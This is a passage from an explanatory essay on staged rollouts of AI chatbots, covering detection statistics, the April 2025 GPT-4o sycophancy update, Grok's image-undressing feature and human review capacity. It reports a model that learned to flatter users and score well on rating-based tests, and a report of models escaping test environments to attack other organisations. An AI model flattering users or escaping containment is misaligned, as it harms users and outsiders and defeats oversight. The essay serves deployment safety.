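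The condition for opening the chatbot to everyone is ten times as strict as the earlier ones. At one failure in 10,000 uses, a million users already take up the whole harm budget, so the company has to reduce the rate to one in 100,000 before it admits the other nine million, or else keep the release at 10% of users.

Much of Google's advice carries over. The company should choose the 1% and the 10% at random, because volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, who may notice different faults from other people. It should keep each person on one version instead of assigning each conversation separately. Google recommends the same for long computing jobs, because work that passes between the old and new versions blurs the comparison. Google also warns against comparing the weeks before a release with the weeks after it. For example, if the chatbot launched at the start of the flu season, health questions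 would change whatever the company did.

Google suggests using at most a dozen measurements, ranked by how clearly they indicate a problem that users would notice. If the limits are too strict, the alarms go off so often that staff start to ignore them.

### What a 1% trial can detect

The 100,000 people in the 1% stage should experience about 100 failures a week but only one injury on average. At that rate, more than a third of weeks would have no injuries, so a week without one is almost no evidence of safety.

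If the true failure rate were twice what the company expected, it would see about 18 injuries over nine weeks instead of nine. An alarm set at 15 injuries would catch the doubled rate about 80% of the time. If the rate were as expected, the alarm would go off by mistake about 4% of the time. Counting failures instead of injuries gives the same certainty much sooner.

| What the company counts | Expected a week | If the failure rate doubles | Time to detect the change |
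|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 100 | 200 | 15 hours |
| Injuries | 1 | 2 | 9 weeks |
| Injuries that someone reports, if one in ten | 0.1 | 0.2 | 90 weeks |

A company that waited for reports of harm would therefore finish the rollout long before it had an answer, so it has to look for the failures itself.

That takes work, because the 100 failures are scattered among a million conversations. Someone reading conversations at random would find, on average, one failure in every 10,000. An automated grader that caught 80% of failures and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 good answers would flag about 1,080 conversations a week, including 80 real failures. At three minutes each, people could check them all in 54 hours. If the failure rate doubled, total flags would rise only to about 1,160, but confirmed failures would rise from 80 to 160.

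The company also has to measure the trial group's error rate separately. In Google's example, a faulty release fails 20% of requests but handles only 5% of traffic, so the error rate for the whole service rises by just one percentage point. Engineers who watched only the total might mistake that rise for ordinary variation.

The rule of three helps to set the size of each step. If a kind of failure never appears in a week of one million uses at the 1% stage, it could still happen up to three times per million uses. That means up to 30 failures a week at the 10% stage, but up to 300 if the company goes straight from 1% to everyone.

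### Harms that take months to appear

More users cannot make up for less time when a harm develops slowly. Suppose dependence on a chatbot takes ten weeks to develop and affects one user in 1,000. A company that gave the chatbot to 10,000 volunteers would find about ten dependent users after ten weeks. If it instead gave the chatbot to ten million people and checked after one week, it would find none, although about 10,000 of them would be on course to become dependent.

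Google's guidance recommends that trials involving slow computing jobs, such as video encoding, last at least as long as one complete job. By the same rule, an AI trial should last at least as long as a harm takes to appear, which is a single conversation for a wrong dose but may be several months for dependence or lost skills.

The company doesn't have to stop for months at every stage, since the early groups keep using the chatbot while later ones join. Under the plan above, the volunteers would have used it for at least 20 weeks before everyone gets access, the 1% group for at least 16 and the 10% group for at least 12. That is long enough for a harm that takes ten weeks to develop to show up in all three groups, but not for one that takes a year. The company should measure dependence from the volunteer stage onward, because withdrawing a chatbot distresses people who have become attached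 to it.

Time between stages helps only if someone is looking for the right problems. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that an early sign of trouble came in March 2025, when people emailed Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders about incredible conversations with ChatGPT. They said it understood them as no person ever had. The company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation at the time, but not yet for psychological distress.

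### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A month later OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had passed a small user trial but went wrong within days. It made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

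The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Google recommends small, self-contained releases partly because they are easier to reverse.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the few users who tried the new model in an A/B test (a live comparison of two versions) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company was already researching related problems such as emotional reliance. With only the testers' impressions as a reason to hold back the update, OpenAI chose to launch it.

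The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI monitored the results for two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company quickly removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable.

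According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If the company had kept the rollout at 1% of them for the same long weekend, the update would have reached at most five million people.

### Which gate failed

The failure came at the decision to move from the A/B test to the full release. OpenAI's testers had given a warning, but the company had no rule that allowed the warning to stop the launch. At the time, the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested answers about suicide and health, but it used its checks for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.

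The A/B test could not have caught the problem, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and then judged it partly by users' ratings. A model that had learned to flatter was therefore likely to score well. A bigger trial would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the answers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that people in the trial were more likely to come back to this version every day, and that the company gave priority to performance metrics when it made its decision.

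The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a specific warning and needed better rules for acting on it more than it needed better tests.

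A pause at 1% or 10% might still have helped. Many users complained publicly as soon as the update reached everyone, and a group of five million would probably have included enough such users for OpenAI to notice. But this is uncertain, since the people in the A/B test had not alerted OpenAI to the problem.

OpenAI decided to roll back fairly quickly, but the version it restored had a similar fault. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version that the company restored. OpenAI did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A test that only compares a new version with the last one will miss a fault that both share. Google therefore advises engineers to check absolute standards as well as the difference between the new version and the old one. For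 sycophancy, engineers could test the model on a fixed set of bad ideas and set a limit on how many it may praise.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI promised to treat problems with behaviour, including personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testers' impressions, let volunteers try some models before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

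There is good evidence that OpenAI added the tests. Its August 2025 safety report on GPT-5 included results on sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a comparison by Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford, in which GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI has since worked on that weakness. It reports testing summaries of safety-related context across several conversations, and says that safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. The replay of real conversations described earlier also improved testing before release.

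The promise to block launches is much harder to check, because companies seldom announce launches they cancel. The pressure to please users continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

A year later, a deadline again seems to have outweighed a warning, this time about security. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, reports that two employees had told executives that the company was not securing its models well enough during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. Models later escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. OpenAI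 says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues. Even the first stage of an agent's rollout can therefore harm outsiders, so staff need to contain the system before they start using it.

A deployer can reduce this pressure by writing down the conditions for each stage before the trial begins and giving someone who isn't responsible for the release date the power to stop the rollout. A tester's unexplained doubt could trigger an automatic delay of a few days while others look for the cause. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to find out before 24 April why its testers felt uneasy.

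### Grok's image editing

Grok's image-editing feature had a fault so common that a very small first stage could have revealed it. The feature launched on X on 29 December 2025 and let people upload photographs of strangers and digitally undress them. Requests peaked at 199,612 on 2 January, according to Briefly's repost of a Guardian article, *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*.

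AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by a Paris nonprofit, examined more than 20,000 of the images and found that 53% showed people in minimal attire and about 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. If the first day's images were similar, an employee who looked at 100 of them would have seen about 50 that showed people in minimal attire. Unlike the health chatbot's rare wrong doses, this fault could be found without statistics. The company needed someone to review the images and a rule that images like these would stop the release.

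Estimates of the total vary with the definition. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok made over 11 days. It estimated that three million were sexualised, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The New York Times (2026) estimated 1.8 million, counting only images of women. Sampling error is too small to explain the gap. Sampling error matters more for the figure on children, which corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample.

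The restrictions came in steps. On 9 January xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers (Nolan, 2026, in Fortune). This covered only requests to the Grok account on X, and the "edit image" button on pictures posted to X remained available (Gold, *After ‘Digital Undressing’ Criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok Limits Some Image Generation*). On 14 January X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers. X also stopped users from generating such images in places where they are illegal (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Engadget reported that the separate Grok app could still undress people in images.

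Limiting the feature to subscribers reduced the number of users but not the chance that a given request would produce an abusive image. The later block addressed that fault, but only on some routes to the feature. Before a launch, a deployer should list every way to reach a feature, including apps, buttons and other companies' products, and test a switch that turns them all off.

Governments and regulators acted after most of the damage was done. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, announced an investigation on 12 January and was still publishing updates on it in October (Ofcom, 2026). If only 1% of users had received the feature at first, and had used it at the same rate, they would have made about 30,000 sexualised images in 11 days instead of three million. The number might have been lower still, because the trend spread as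 people saw one another's pictures. But even 30,000 is far too many when a reviewer could have found the fault in the first hour.

### Whether human reviewers can keep up

A company can measure a failure rate by having reviewers check a random sample of conversations, and the sample can be about the same size whether it has a million users or a billion. But helping the people in each dangerous conversation takes more reviewers as the number of users grows, because the company has to reach all of those people.

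At the 1% stage, checking the health chatbot's flagged conversations takes 54 hours a week. With ten million users and the same failure rate, the grader would flag about 108,000 conversations a week, and checking them all would take 5,400 hours, the work of about 150 full-time reviewers. If each person asked three times as many questions, the company would need about 460 reviewers. A better grader would reduce this work, since more than nine in ten of the flags are false.

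The numbers for ChatGPT are far larger. An estimated 1.2 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI would need about 5,700 full-time reviewers to spend ten minutes on each of them.

OpenAI does not try to have people review all such conversations. It says that ChatGPT directs users who express suicidal intent to crisis lines, and that a "small team" reviews conversations in which its systems detect plans to harm others. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that must search millions of messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

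Many more people reportedly read ChatGPT conversations to help improve OpenAI's models. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes this work based on leaked documents, and *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of readers in the hundreds. Counting them as safety staff would greatly overstate how many people are looking for users in danger.

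OpenAI plans to automate most of this work. It says it will build fully automated systems to detect safety problems, and that only the most serious cases may reach a small, vetted team. It has also had AI models examine millions of conversations, and they found some problems that people apparently could not perceive. Automated review can grow with use, but it may share the blind spots of the model it checks. A small human team can still measure those blind spots by reading a random sample of the conversations that the system did not flag. This could become harder under OpenAI's planned encryption, which would make conversations inaccessible to everyone but the user, so the company would have to rely on volunteers who agree to share theirs.

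A company could use review delays to decide when to pause a rollout. For example, it could stop admitting new users whenever the most urgent cases wait more than an hour for review.

### What real use can and cannot teach

Some people object to long tests because certain failures appear only in real use. OpenAI says, for example, that it saw how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice only after they had started.

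OpenAI releases a system and strengthens the safeguards as problems emerge, an approach it calls iterative deployment. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 of its launches, resigned in 2026 over this approach. He wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wants safeguards closer to those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, as The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports.

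For ordinary failures, the need for real use is a reason to release to a small group first. It doesn't justify giving an update to 500 million people within two days. People in the early stages take a risk on behalf of everyone else. Volunteers can agree to that, but people a company selects at random often don't know they are in a trial, so the company should tell them and let them leave.

Robinson's argument is much stronger when one user could cause a catastrophe, because a company can't rely on learning from failures when even one would be unacceptable. The capability thresholds described earlier therefore have to work before the first stage begins. Attackers may also ignore a small trial and wait for the full release, which would make the system look safer than it is.

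Staged release will also miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in ten million uses has about a 10% chance of appearing in a week at the 1% stage, but would happen about ten times a week once all ten million users have access. Effects that depend on everyone using a system, such as publishers' reactions to a new ranking, may not appear until the last stage. The company therefore has to keep monitoring after the full launch and keep the old version ready.

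Some staged releases cannot be reversed. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages during 2019 because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The stages gave researchers nine months to study the risks, but they limited the size of the model rather than the number of users. Anyone could download each version and keep it, so OpenAI could have delayed the next version but could not have withdrawn those already released.
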